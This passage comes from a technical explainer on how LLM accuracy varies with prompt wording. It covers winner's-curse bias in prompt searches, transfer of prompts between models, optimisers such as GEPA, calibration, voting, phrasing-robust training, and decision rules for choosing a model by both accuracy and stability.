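Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured this on eight set-ups of Qwen2.5-7B that combined zero or five examples, chain-of-thought on or off, and two temperatures. When all eight answered the same 64 MMLU-Pro questions, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each set-up answered its own eight questions, the winner's score was 18.9 points too high, partly because each had only eight questions. Sharing the questions takes the same number of labels but eight times as many model calls, which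 is usually worthwhile because calls are cheaper than labels.

A set-up can still be a good choice even if its score is too high. With the 64 shared questions, the winner's true accuracy was only 0.4 points below that of the best set-up. The overestimate matters more when the shop decides whether the new prompt is worth its price, or reports its accuracy to someone else.

The shop also needs a held-out set of labelled items that play no part in the search, because using shared items doesn't remove the error. It might use 300 reviews to choose a prompt, then run that prompt and the old one once each on the other 200. If it keeps trying new prompts until one does well on those 200, those reviews become part of the search and the scores on them are inflated too.

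A prompt search that reuses a small test set can overstate accuracy. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, it was 1 to 5 points above. Scoring just the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

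### What the winner costs to run

The shop pays for the search once, but it pays for the winning strategy on every call. At the prices in the first table, 1,000 calls cost $0.25 with the zero-shot prompt, $0.40 with the one-shot prompt and $1.72 with chain-of-thought. After about 40,000 reviews, chain-of-thought will have cost over $59 more than zero-shot, which is more than the shop spent on the calls for the search.

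If chain-of-thought is 2 percentage points more accurate, it gives 20 more correct labels per 1,000 reviews for an extra $1.47, or about 7 cents per additional correct label. That is worth paying if a wrong label means an angry customer gets the wrong reply, but not if the labels are only used in a monthly chart. The extra seconds matter when a person is waiting, but hardly matter when the program runs overnight.

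Caching can reduce the cost of long instructions and examples. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the fixed part of a prompt for five minutes, and on Haiku it charges a tenth of the normal price each time a later call reuses that part. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of written reasoning, because reasoning is output.

A prompt search can also lower running costs by making a cheaper model good enough. In the chess tests, an optimised prompt raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9%, ahead of Luna and Muse Spark, which no optimised prompt improved significantly. The winning prompts averaged 930 characters, or roughly 230 tokens, so Flash Lite probably remained much cheaper to run than either model.

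### Moving a prompt to another model

Changing the model means searching for a prompt again, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. Lesort and colleagues took the best optimised prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on seven other models. Across the 49 pairings, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The only prompt that helped all seven others came from one of the weakest models, and its gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points. A large gain on the old model is therefore a poor guide to how a prompt will perform on the new one.

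*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a slightly worse result for 11 models that judged how one statement relates to another. Prompts optimised for one model changed about one in ten of the other models' answers and lowered their accuracy by 1.4% on average.

Other tests suggest that part of the gain often carries over to other models. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually also beat the starting prompt on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, though generally by less. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat. Prompts with task instructions optimised for Qwen3.5-9B matched or beat the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B. Optimising a different part of the prompt consistently helped Qwen, but the resulting prompts mostly did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma.

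How well a shortened prompt transfers also depends on the model receiving it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts as far as each model allowed, then swapped them among six models. One prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other five, while Qwen-2.5-72B performed well with most of the prompts shortened for other models. Shortening a prompt for one model may remove something that another model needs.

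Prompts may transfer better within a model family. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), ten system prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B also made creative answers from two larger Qwen3 models (30 and 32 billion parameters) more varied and original. Prompts found on Llama and Mistral models kept only about two thirds of the gain in variety when moved to Qwen3-1.7B. These results are for creativity and may not hold for accuracy.

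A new version of the same model can still break a working prompt. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) report in *PromptResponse* that Chen and colleagues found GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. That case is old, and the drop alone doesn't show whether a new prompt would have restored the accuracy. Most newer tests compare different models rather than successive versions of one model, so less is known about the risk of a routine upgrade.

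The shop doesn't need to run a full search after every upgrade. It can first test its old prompt and a short, clear zero-shot prompt on the 200 held-out reviews with the new model. This takes 400 calls and costs less than a dollar on Haiku, even with written reasoning. If the old prompt still beats the zero-shot prompt by a useful margin and hasn't lost accuracy, the shop can keep it.

### Predicting which wordings will fail

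The cheapest way to find a good prompt would be to predict which prompts will work without calling the model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible. Its dataset, PromptSET, contains 11,469 questions, with nine rewordings of each. The questions come from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The task was to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-NeMo would answer a given wording correctly.

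On TriviaQA, the best method for predicting whether a model could answer a question was a trained text classifier, with about 66% accuracy. Llama's predictions of its own ability were nearly always "yes" and were correct 49% of the time.

On HotpotQA, the best accuracy in predicting whether Llama would answer a given wording correctly was 71%. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama answered only about 11% of the wordings correctly, so always predicting failure would have been about 89% accurate. A method can also score well on this task by identifying hard questions, without detecting any effect of wording. Predicting which of two wordings of the same question will do better is probably harder.

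### Testing a sample of the grid

A developer who can't predict the results can still avoid testing every prompt on every item. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval, which fills in most of the grid from a small sample. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Select prompt–item pairs at random, but so that every prompt gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of prompts.
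2. Run and mark only those pairs.
3. Find a quality θ for each prompt and a difficulty β for each item that best fit the marks, using the formula P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).
4. Use the formula to predict the missing marks, then average the real and predicted marks for each prompt.

A prompt with θ = 1 has an 82% chance of producing a correct answer on an easy item with β = −0.5 and a 27% chance on a hard one with β = 2. If a prompt was tested mostly on hard items, the estimate of θ is adjusted for their difficulty, whereas a simple average score would make the prompt look bad. More elaborate versions of the model also use features of the prompt's text, so that results for one prompt help estimate θ for similar prompts.

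On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of accuracy across 100 prompt templates using only as many marked answers as it takes to test two templates in full. In most cases, 200 marked answers were enough to estimate the median, but more were needed for the best and worst templates, which many deployers care about. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what an unskilled user might get.

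Two full tests take the shop 1,000 calls, which is about 33 calls per prompt when divided among 30 prompts. That is enough to drop the clearly bad prompts but not to separate two good ones that differ by 2 points. PromptEval also gives each prompt a single quality score, so it would not reveal changing answers like model B's.

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues compared ways of choosing a prompt on a much larger body of data. They collected 250 million answers from small open models while varying the phrasing, the numbering and order of the options, the separators between them, and the number of examples. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours and would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service. Other researchers can use the data to simulate a prompt search without running a model.

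In simulated zero-shot searches, choosing the best phrasing, numbering style and separator separately worked better than taking the complete prompt with the highest score so far. Each complete prompt is tested only a few times, so the highest score may be partly luck, as in the winner's curse. With 13 phrasings, 6 numbering styles and 7 separators, there are 546 possible prompts, so 5,460 calls give only 10 scored answers per prompt but 910 per numbering style. Taking the best observed prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. Choosing features separately can fail if they interact, for example if one phrasing works only with numbered options.

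Results from other models are a weak guide to which template to pick, though. Maia Polo and colleagues ran the same 100 templates on 15 open models and found that no template did consistently better than the others across models.

### Letting a program search

Automatic prompt optimisers write new prompts as well as testing them. One of them, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), starts with a prompt, a set of training items and a separate validation set:

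1. Score the starting prompt on the validation set and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring those that do best on some part of the validation set, even if their average is not the highest.
3. Run that prompt on a few training items and record the replies, the marks and comments on what went wrong.
4. Have a second model study the failures and write a revised prompt.
5. Test the revision on the few training items and, if it does better, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
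6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation score.

Hu and Tang ran GEPA on Qwen3.5-4B with a budget of 1,000 scored answers. Held-out accuracy rose by about 19 points on TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types, and by 1 to 2 points on Banking77, where it sorts bank customers' requests into 77 types. Accuracy didn't rise on GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%. On Haiku, 1,000 of the shop's calls would cost between $0.25 and $1.72, plus the cost of the second model's rewrites and any extra length in the new prompts.

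The scores that GEPA used to choose its best prompt implied much larger gains than the real ones when it had only 16 validation items: 39 points on TREC and 19 on Banking77. With 256 items, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but scoring each new prompt used so much of the budget that GEPA found only three. The real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt with 16 items, it reported a further gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first improvement on a very short prompt.

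Lesort and colleagues compared GEPA with five other optimisers on eight models. The 141 searches and 24 baseline tests cost about $800 in total, or an average of less than $5 each. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was the 7.6 points for Flash Lite, and the next largest was about 2 points, or 11 of the 559 test puzzles. The smaller gains are less certain because the significance tests accounted for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. No optimiser raised Luna's average, and one that only added solved examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

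Better puzzle scores also didn't lead to clearly better play when three of the improved models played against a chess engine. The shop could have the same problem if its labelled reviews differ from the ones that arrive later.

Rewriting prompts without testing them can make results worse. Thureck and colleagues had GPT-4o solve five versions of the HumanEval problems ten times each. GPT-4o did significantly worse on the version rewritten by a Mistral model than on the original, and slightly better when the original text was put into a consistent JSON format.

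### When the search isn't worth it

The search pays off after this many calls:

total cost of the search ÷ (gain in accuracy × cost of an error − extra running cost per call)

Suppose the shop spends $1,200 on calls, labels and staff time, and the best prompt it finds is a chain-of-thought prompt that is 2 points more accurate than the old zero-shot prompt. The new prompt costs $0.00147 more per call.

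| Cost of a wrong label | Calls needed to recover $1,200 |
|---|---|
| $5.00 | About 12,000 |
| $0.50 | About 141,000 |
| $0.05 | Never, because running costs exceed the benefit |

If the shop expects to replace the model before it reaches that number, it should settle for a prompt that states the task and the labels clearly. It should do the same if the gain is too small to confirm. If the old and new prompts differ on 10% of items, the difference measured on 200 held-out reviews has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the shop couldn't tell a real gain of 2 points from luck.

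A long search also makes little sense for a model whose accuracy barely changes with the prompt, as with the strongest models on the LSAT. The shop can check for this with a few prompts and a few hundred items and, if so, use the cheapest prompt. Where many users write their own prompts, finding the best wording improves only the part of the prompt that the developer controls.

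## Methods that steady the output, and their price

A developer who can't find a prompt that works everywhere can try to make the answers depend less on the prompt. Some methods make the prompt clearer, some correct or combine the model's outputs, and others train the model on many phrasings.

### Clearer prompts

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for what steady prompts have in common. They took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations, and had one model rewrite each in ten ways. The rewrites were paraphrases, changes of style, vaguer versions, and versions with typos or irrelevant background added. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in all, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100.

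Instructions with higher average scores also varied less across their eleven versions. The best-fitting line was

mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70% of the variance in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of it is arithmetic. If all eleven answers score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 40, the mean falls to about 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 15, so one bad answer moves both numbers.

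The steadier instructions more often contained technical terms ("validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs") and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". To test whether these features help, Xie and colleagues built a program that adds them to a prompt and ran it on 2,000 samples for each of six tasks. The table gives the judge model's scores.

| Task | Mean before and after | Standard deviation before and after |
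|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2, 83.2 | 13.0, 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5, 80.3 | 14.2, 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8, 84.7 | 11.8, 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7, 78.5 | 13.1, 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5, 81.5 | 8.7, 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9, 72.6 | 9.1, 4.3 |

The paper's headline 40.7% reduction in "variance" for code is a fall in the standard deviation of another score, Rouge-L. The variance itself fell by 65%. Rouge-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer, so neither figure shows whether the code ran.

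For health questions and creative writing, the answers became steadier but worse on average. That trade may be worthwhile if the weaker answers improve. One standard deviation below the mean, the health score rose from 74.8 to 77.1, but the creative writing score fell from 69.7 to 68.3.

Some of the added stability also comes from narrower requests. In one example, the original prompt asked for a Python function to sort a list, and the improved prompt named the QuickSort method. The answers vary less, but a user who would have accepted Python's built-in sorting function now gets a longer program. A fixed prompt needs one rewrite and uses some extra input tokens. If users write their own prompts, every request needs an extra call to rewrite the prompt.

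### Calibration

Calibration corrects a model's bias towards particular labels after the model has computed their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues measure this bias by giving the model a content-free input such as "N/A". For every real item, the developer then divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the earlier example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Suppose it gives a real review 55%:

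| Label | Review | "N/A" | Review ÷ "N/A" | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.89 | 43% |
| Negative | 0.45 | 0.382 | 1.18 | 57% |

The label changes to Negative. With two labels, the correction moves the cutoff for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no labelled data and only one extra call per prompt.

Calibration improved GPT-3's accuracy more reliably than its stability. Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions on AG News and TREC with zero, one, four and eight examples, and average accuracy rose in all 16 cases. With four examples on AG News, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. But the standard deviation fell in only six of the 12 cases with examples, and five of those six were for the larger model.

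Pecher and colleagues compared calibration with other remedies on newer models, using an empty text as the content-free input. Each cell gives mean accuracy over ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets. The second and third columns start from minimal prompts.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Calibrated | Two examples per label | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple choice | 51.2% (20.7) | 52.0% (19.9) | 66.7% (2.4) | 68.9% (0.7) |
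| Llama-3.2-3B base, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 83.3% (4.7) | 56.6% (11.6) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama-2-13B base, news topics | 60.5% (7.6) | 45.9% (7.9) | 76.8% (1.3) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Pecher and colleagues conclude that examples reduce sensitivity as effectively as calibration. That holds for most of their results with instruction-tuned models, but each method also fails badly at least once in these rows. For an instruction-tuned model, stating the task in full is the sensible first step because it did best in the first row and requires no examples or probabilities.

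A content-free input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model reasonably leans towards "entailment". The correction then penalises that label on real items.

The paper's alternative estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled items. For each label, the developer averages its log probability over the batch and subtracts that average from the label's log probability on each item. This works if the labels are about equally common; otherwise, the method treats a real imbalance as bias.

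Suppose nine of ten reviews are positive. The model gives seven of them a 95% chance of being positive and the other two 80%, and it gives the negative review 10%. All ten labels are right before calibration. The average log odds are

[7 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 2 × ln(0.80/0.20) + ln(0.10/0.90)] ÷ 10 = 2.12

which corresponds to a cutoff of 89%. The two reviews at 80% now become Negative, and accuracy falls to 80%.

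### Voting over several prompts

A developer can also run each item with several prompts and take the most common answer. This helps more when the prompts fail on different items. For the invented model B, at least two of the three answers to each item are right, so voting raises its accuracy from 70% to 100%. Model A fails on the same items with every prompt, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

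Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly with every prompt, and the other 40 correctly with only a quarter of prompts. A single prompt averages 70%. A vote over three randomly chosen prompts averages 66%, because the wrong answer usually wins on the 40 hard items. With more prompts, accuracy approaches 60% and the answers become almost perfectly stable. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, for repeated samples from one model, a vote's accuracy converges to the share of items on which the right answer is the most common one.

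Voting works better for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no questions. If the wrong answers to a mathematics problem are all different, the right answer can win with two votes out of five.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 1/0.3 = 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, was meant to lower the correlation, but it did not help in the paper's tests on competition mathematics.

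Models can share errors, so a vote among different models doesn't necessarily beat the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the errors in a vote limited to the best models are less independent.

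A vote over five prompts costs about five times as much as one call. With three prompts, a developer can save money by sending the third only when the first two disagree, which gives the same result as sending all three. If the first two disagree on 10% of items, the average is 2.1 calls per item instead of 3. A person might also want to check the items on which they disagree.

### Training on many phrasings

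Training can make a model's output more stable across prompts without adding computation to later calls. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on several phrasings of each instruction. A consistency term can be added to penalise differences in the model's output probabilities between phrasings of the same item. Contrastive training instead pushes the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and those of different items apart.

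*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compares these methods and adds a new one. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks did not appear in training, using 5 to 15 phrasings for each test dataset.

The thesis first asks whether some phrasings are bad for every item or whether each item has its own bad phrasings. It compares two gaps:

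interaction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasing on the whole dataset ÷ average gap between the best and worst phrasing on a single item)

The interaction is 0 if the same phrasing is best for every item and another is worst for every item. For model B, the gap in overall accuracy is 0 and the average gap per item is 0.9, so the interaction is 100%. The interaction averaged 54% in Sadrieh's thesis, so choosing the phrasing with the best overall accuracy removes less than half of the average item's gap. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few phrasings did badly throughout, and over 70% on two other kinds of task. The thesis describes this figure as the share of per-example variability that comes from the interaction between phrasing and item, but it is a ratio of gaps, not a share of statistical variance.

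Sadrieh traces part of the problem to training. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the error. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient in Llama-3.2-1B for each phrasing of the same items. For 57% of the weights, at least two of these gradients specified changes in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

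The new methods merge the gradients differently. One of them, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

If three phrasings produce the entries 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7 for the same weight, their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive entries. This gives 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.1. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the entries in the first step and scales up the rest.

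The table gives results for the two small models, in which Sadrieh trained all the weights. The first number is the average Rouge-L score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the variance of an item's score across phrasings, averaged over items the model answers acceptably with at least one phrasing.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 0.481, 0.149 | 0.521, 0.133 |
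| Many phrasings, shuffled | 0.522, 0.114 | 0.548, 0.124 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.521, 0.124 | 0.511, 0.143 |
| Contrastive | 0.510, 0.119 | 0.545, 0.130 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500, 0.067 | 0.541, 0.056 |

Training on many phrasings mainly raised the average score, while merging cut the variance by 41% and 55% compared with shuffled phrasings but slightly lowered accuracy. The size of the reduction depends on how Sadrieh scored the answers. A Rouge-L score of just 0.375 was enough for an item to count as acceptable. If only items with a perfect answer under at least one phrasing count, the reduction for Llama-3.2-1B shrinks from 41% to 21%. When Sadrieh had the models rank the answer options, merging reduced the variance by only 8% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides sensitivity that appears when a model writes its answer, which is how most people use models. But the result still suggests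 that merging did little to steady the models' preferences between options.

Merging also made some errors consistent. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the Llama model trained with shuffled phrasings was especially unstable. After merging, the model answered four of them the same way under all seven phrasings. Three of those answers were right. The fourth was wrong, although the model had answered that question correctly under three of the phrasings before merging.

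Sadrieh fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. Merging lost its advantage on these models. The consistency penalty gave the lowest variance on the Llama model, and Prompt-TIES did slightly worse than shuffled phrasings on the Qwen model. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA updates can't be merged weight by weight. Merging also needs more memory during training because it stores a gradient for each phrasing.

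Training on all the phrasings instead of one reduced Qwen3-0.6B's variance by 53% on new items from the training tasks, but by only 11% on unseen tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one fixed task is closer to the first case, so plain training on many phrasings may stabilize the model more than the table suggests.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, use almost the same set-up without gradient merging. They prefer one phrasing per training batch, whereas the thesis recommends shuffling the phrasings. The two approaches gave similar results on most models, so the choice probably matters less than having many phrasings. After every method they tested, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of performance.

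They also compared training with putting four solved examples in the prompt. The examples raised the untrained Llama-3.2-1B's score from 0.05 to only 0.19, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.48. The much stronger Qwen3-8B scored 0.66 with examples, compared with 0.63 after fine-tuning on one phrasing and 0.67 after the best training on many phrasings. Training is therefore worthwhile mainly for weak models, or for very large numbers of calls, since examples add to the cost of each call.

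### The methods side by side

These studies test their methods on different tasks, but in *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the same 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and varied only the prompt's format, such as separators, capitals and option numbering, with ten formats per task. The baseline was a prompt with two examples.

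The table shows how many of the eight models had a significantly smaller range between formats than the baseline. It also gives each method's average rank for prediction quality (1 is best), first with balanced labels and then with 90% of items in one class.

| Method | Smaller range | Rank, balanced | Rank, unbalanced | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples only | – | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1 |
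| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| LoRA with varied formats | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 |

Batch calibration reduced the range more than any other method when labels were balanced, and it raised average accuracy for all eight models. With unbalanced labels, it did worse than the plain prompt, as the example with nine positive reviews suggests. A shop whose reviews are mostly positive should therefore test it on a realistic sample before using it.

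Averaging the label probabilities over five formats made predictions steadier but less accurate, because one bad format could skew the average. A fifth method, which penalises answers that change when random words in the input change, ranked last for quality and also needed several runs per item.

LoRA training gave by far the best accuracy but hardly reduced the range. Adding a consistency penalty lowered accuracy and widened the range. The accuracy gain depended on training data from the same tasks. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained on a general dataset instead, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model given two examples. New combinations of familiar format features made little difference.

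Results varied less across prompt formats when the model's most probable option was taken as its answer than when the model wrote its answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats was 1.5 points using the most probable option and 16 using written answers. However, written answers had to match the key exactly, so rigid scoring may explain much of this difference. Hua and colleagues found that written answers were the steadier of the two for Gemma-2 when a judge model marked them.

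Accuracy varied less across formats for larger models. On ten of the tasks, the average range was 16 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Some tasks still had ranges of 8 to 10 points on the two larger models. Taking a majority vote over formats reduced the average range to 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, and changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Voting may have avoided the losses from averaging probabilities because a bad format adds only one wrong vote, however much probability the model gives that answer.

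### What works through an API

Users who can only send text to a commercial model and read its reply can still write fuller instructions, add examples and take a majority vote. Calibration and averaging require label probabilities, which some services don't provide. Even when these are available, calibration is poorly suited to reasoning models. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write the label, so the label's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

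Consistency penalties, contrastive training and gradient merging require control of the training program. Customers of fine-tuning services usually have little say in how the training works, but they supply the data, so they can include several phrasings of each item. For a fixed task, this lets them use the simplest of the training methods without access to the model's weights.

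## Choosing a model by accuracy and stability together

None of these methods removes all the variation, so the choice of model still matters. Suppose one model scores 78% with its best prompt and 70% with its worst, while another scores between 74% and 76% with every prompt. A company that always sends the same well-tested prompt should prefer the first model, but one whose staff write their own prompts may get more right answers from the second.

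### Six decision rules

Let aⱼ be a model's accuracy with prompt j, ā its average over all the tested prompts, and s the standard deviation across them.

| Rule | Choose | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | Highest max aⱼ | One tuned prompt that the developer controls |
| Average | Highest ā | Many users who write their own prompts |
| Worst prompt | Highest min aⱼ | Work where errors are very costly |
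| Penalised average | Highest ā − λs | Work where inconsistency has a cost of its own |
| Required minimum | Cheapest model with min aⱼ ≥ T | Regulated work, or agents that act unsupervised |
| Unbeaten set | Every option that no other matches on all counts and beats on at least one | A shortlist when accuracy, speed and memory all matter |

T is the lowest acceptable accuracy, and λ is how many points of average accuracy the developer would give up to lower s by one point.

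In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on who will use it. They recommend accuracy with the best prompt for a developer who builds one application around a fixed template, and average accuracy across prompts for companies that report how a new model performs. They also advise checking the best prompt on new items.

The choice of rule can matter a lot. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best-prompt score among 16 open models, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all the paraphrases. The models are from 2023, and rigid scoring may explain some of the low results.

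A plain average treats every prompt as equally common. A company that knows how often its users send each kind of prompt can weight the accuracies accordingly. In a simple case, a request uses the best prompt with probability q and a random one otherwise:

expected accuracy = q × max aⱼ + (1 − q) × ā

For platforms that offer many tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the best accuracy M with the average:

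combined score = M × [1 − (M − ā)]

This expands to (1 − M) × M + M × ā, which is the same mixture with q = 1 − M. The formula therefore assumes that a model with a best accuracy of 80% receives its best prompt a fifth of the time, and a model with a best accuracy of 60% two fifths of the time. There is no obvious reason why users would behave that way, so a developer who can estimate q should use that estimate instead.

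Cao and colleagues, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for judging a model by its worst result across phrasings of a query, because people with a single question have no test set for finding a good phrasing. For two models, the table gives a judge model's estimate of the percentage of answers that would beat GPT-4 Turbo's. Except in the first row, Cao and colleagues computed each figure across eleven phrasings of each query, then averaged over queries.

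| Measure | Gemma-1.1-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Best phrasing | 62.4 | 54.9 |
| Average | 31.0 | 29.2 |
| Worst phrasing | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Standard deviation | 19.1 | 15.6 |

Gemma scores higher on the best phrasing and on average, while Llama scores higher on the original and worst phrasings, though some of these gaps are very small. With a penalised average, Gemma scores higher if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.54, and Llama scores higher if it is above that.

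Nobody could achieve the best-phrasing scores in practice, because that would require knowing the best phrasing of every query in advance. When Cao and colleagues showed four models pairs of phrasings and asked which would produce the better answer, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

A fair comparison needs the same number of prompts for each model, because extra prompts lower the worst result. Run-to-run noise lowers it further. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right with each of ten prompts, it has only a 35% chance of getting it right with all ten. Noise affects the accuracy of the worst single prompt much less, because it partly averages out over the items.

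A deployer can also raise a model's worst score by combining its predictions across different phrasings of a prompt. When Cao and colleagues averaged Llama-2-70B's next-token probabilities over all eleven phrasings, its worst score rose from 9.4 to 31.4, slightly above its average without the method. However, the method took several times as much computation, and it lowered Llama-2-13B's average from 24.0 to 17.3.

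A required minimum makes sense when no gain elsewhere can make up for a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations set such minimums before they deploy an agent beyond a restricted trial. It also argues that the minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

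Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer service tasks. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but they differed substantially in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. The researchers measured this by dividing accuracy with paraphrases by accuracy with the original instructions, capping the result at 1. A model that is 30% accurate with both gets a 1, while one whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% gets 0.95, so a minimum for this ratio needs to be paired with a minimum for accuracy.

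### Two Gemma models compared

Manik and Wang combine their four benchmarks into one score, with weights of 0.40 for GSM8K, 0.30 for MATH, 0.20 for ARC-Challenge and 0.10 for TruthfulQA. The table shows how the rules apply to their two strongest models.

| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.776 | 0.751 |
| CoT | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| Few-shot CoT | 0.699 | 0.758 |
| Best | 0.776 | 0.758 |
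| Average | 0.733 | 0.750 |
| Worst | 0.699 | 0.742 |
| Range | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Combined score | 0.743 | 0.752 |

The larger model, 26B-A4B, is the better choice only if the developer uses its best prompt. E4B has the higher average accuracy across prompts and the smaller standard deviation, so it also has the higher penalised average, however heavily λ penalises the standard deviation.

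If requests use the best prompt with probability q and a random one of the three otherwise, the larger model gains 0.018 on the best prompt and loses 0.017 on the average. The two models tie when

0.018q = 0.017(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 0.49. The larger model is therefore the better choice if at least half of all requests use its best prompt and the rest are spread evenly over the three strategies.

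If the required minimum is 0.70, the larger model misses it by 0.001 with few-shot CoT. Such a narrow miss means little by itself, so requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach the minimum is safer. E4B passes this test with every strategy, as its lower ends are between 0.712 and 0.728. The larger model passes with the zero-shot prompt (0.748) but not with CoT (0.695) or few-shot CoT (0.668).

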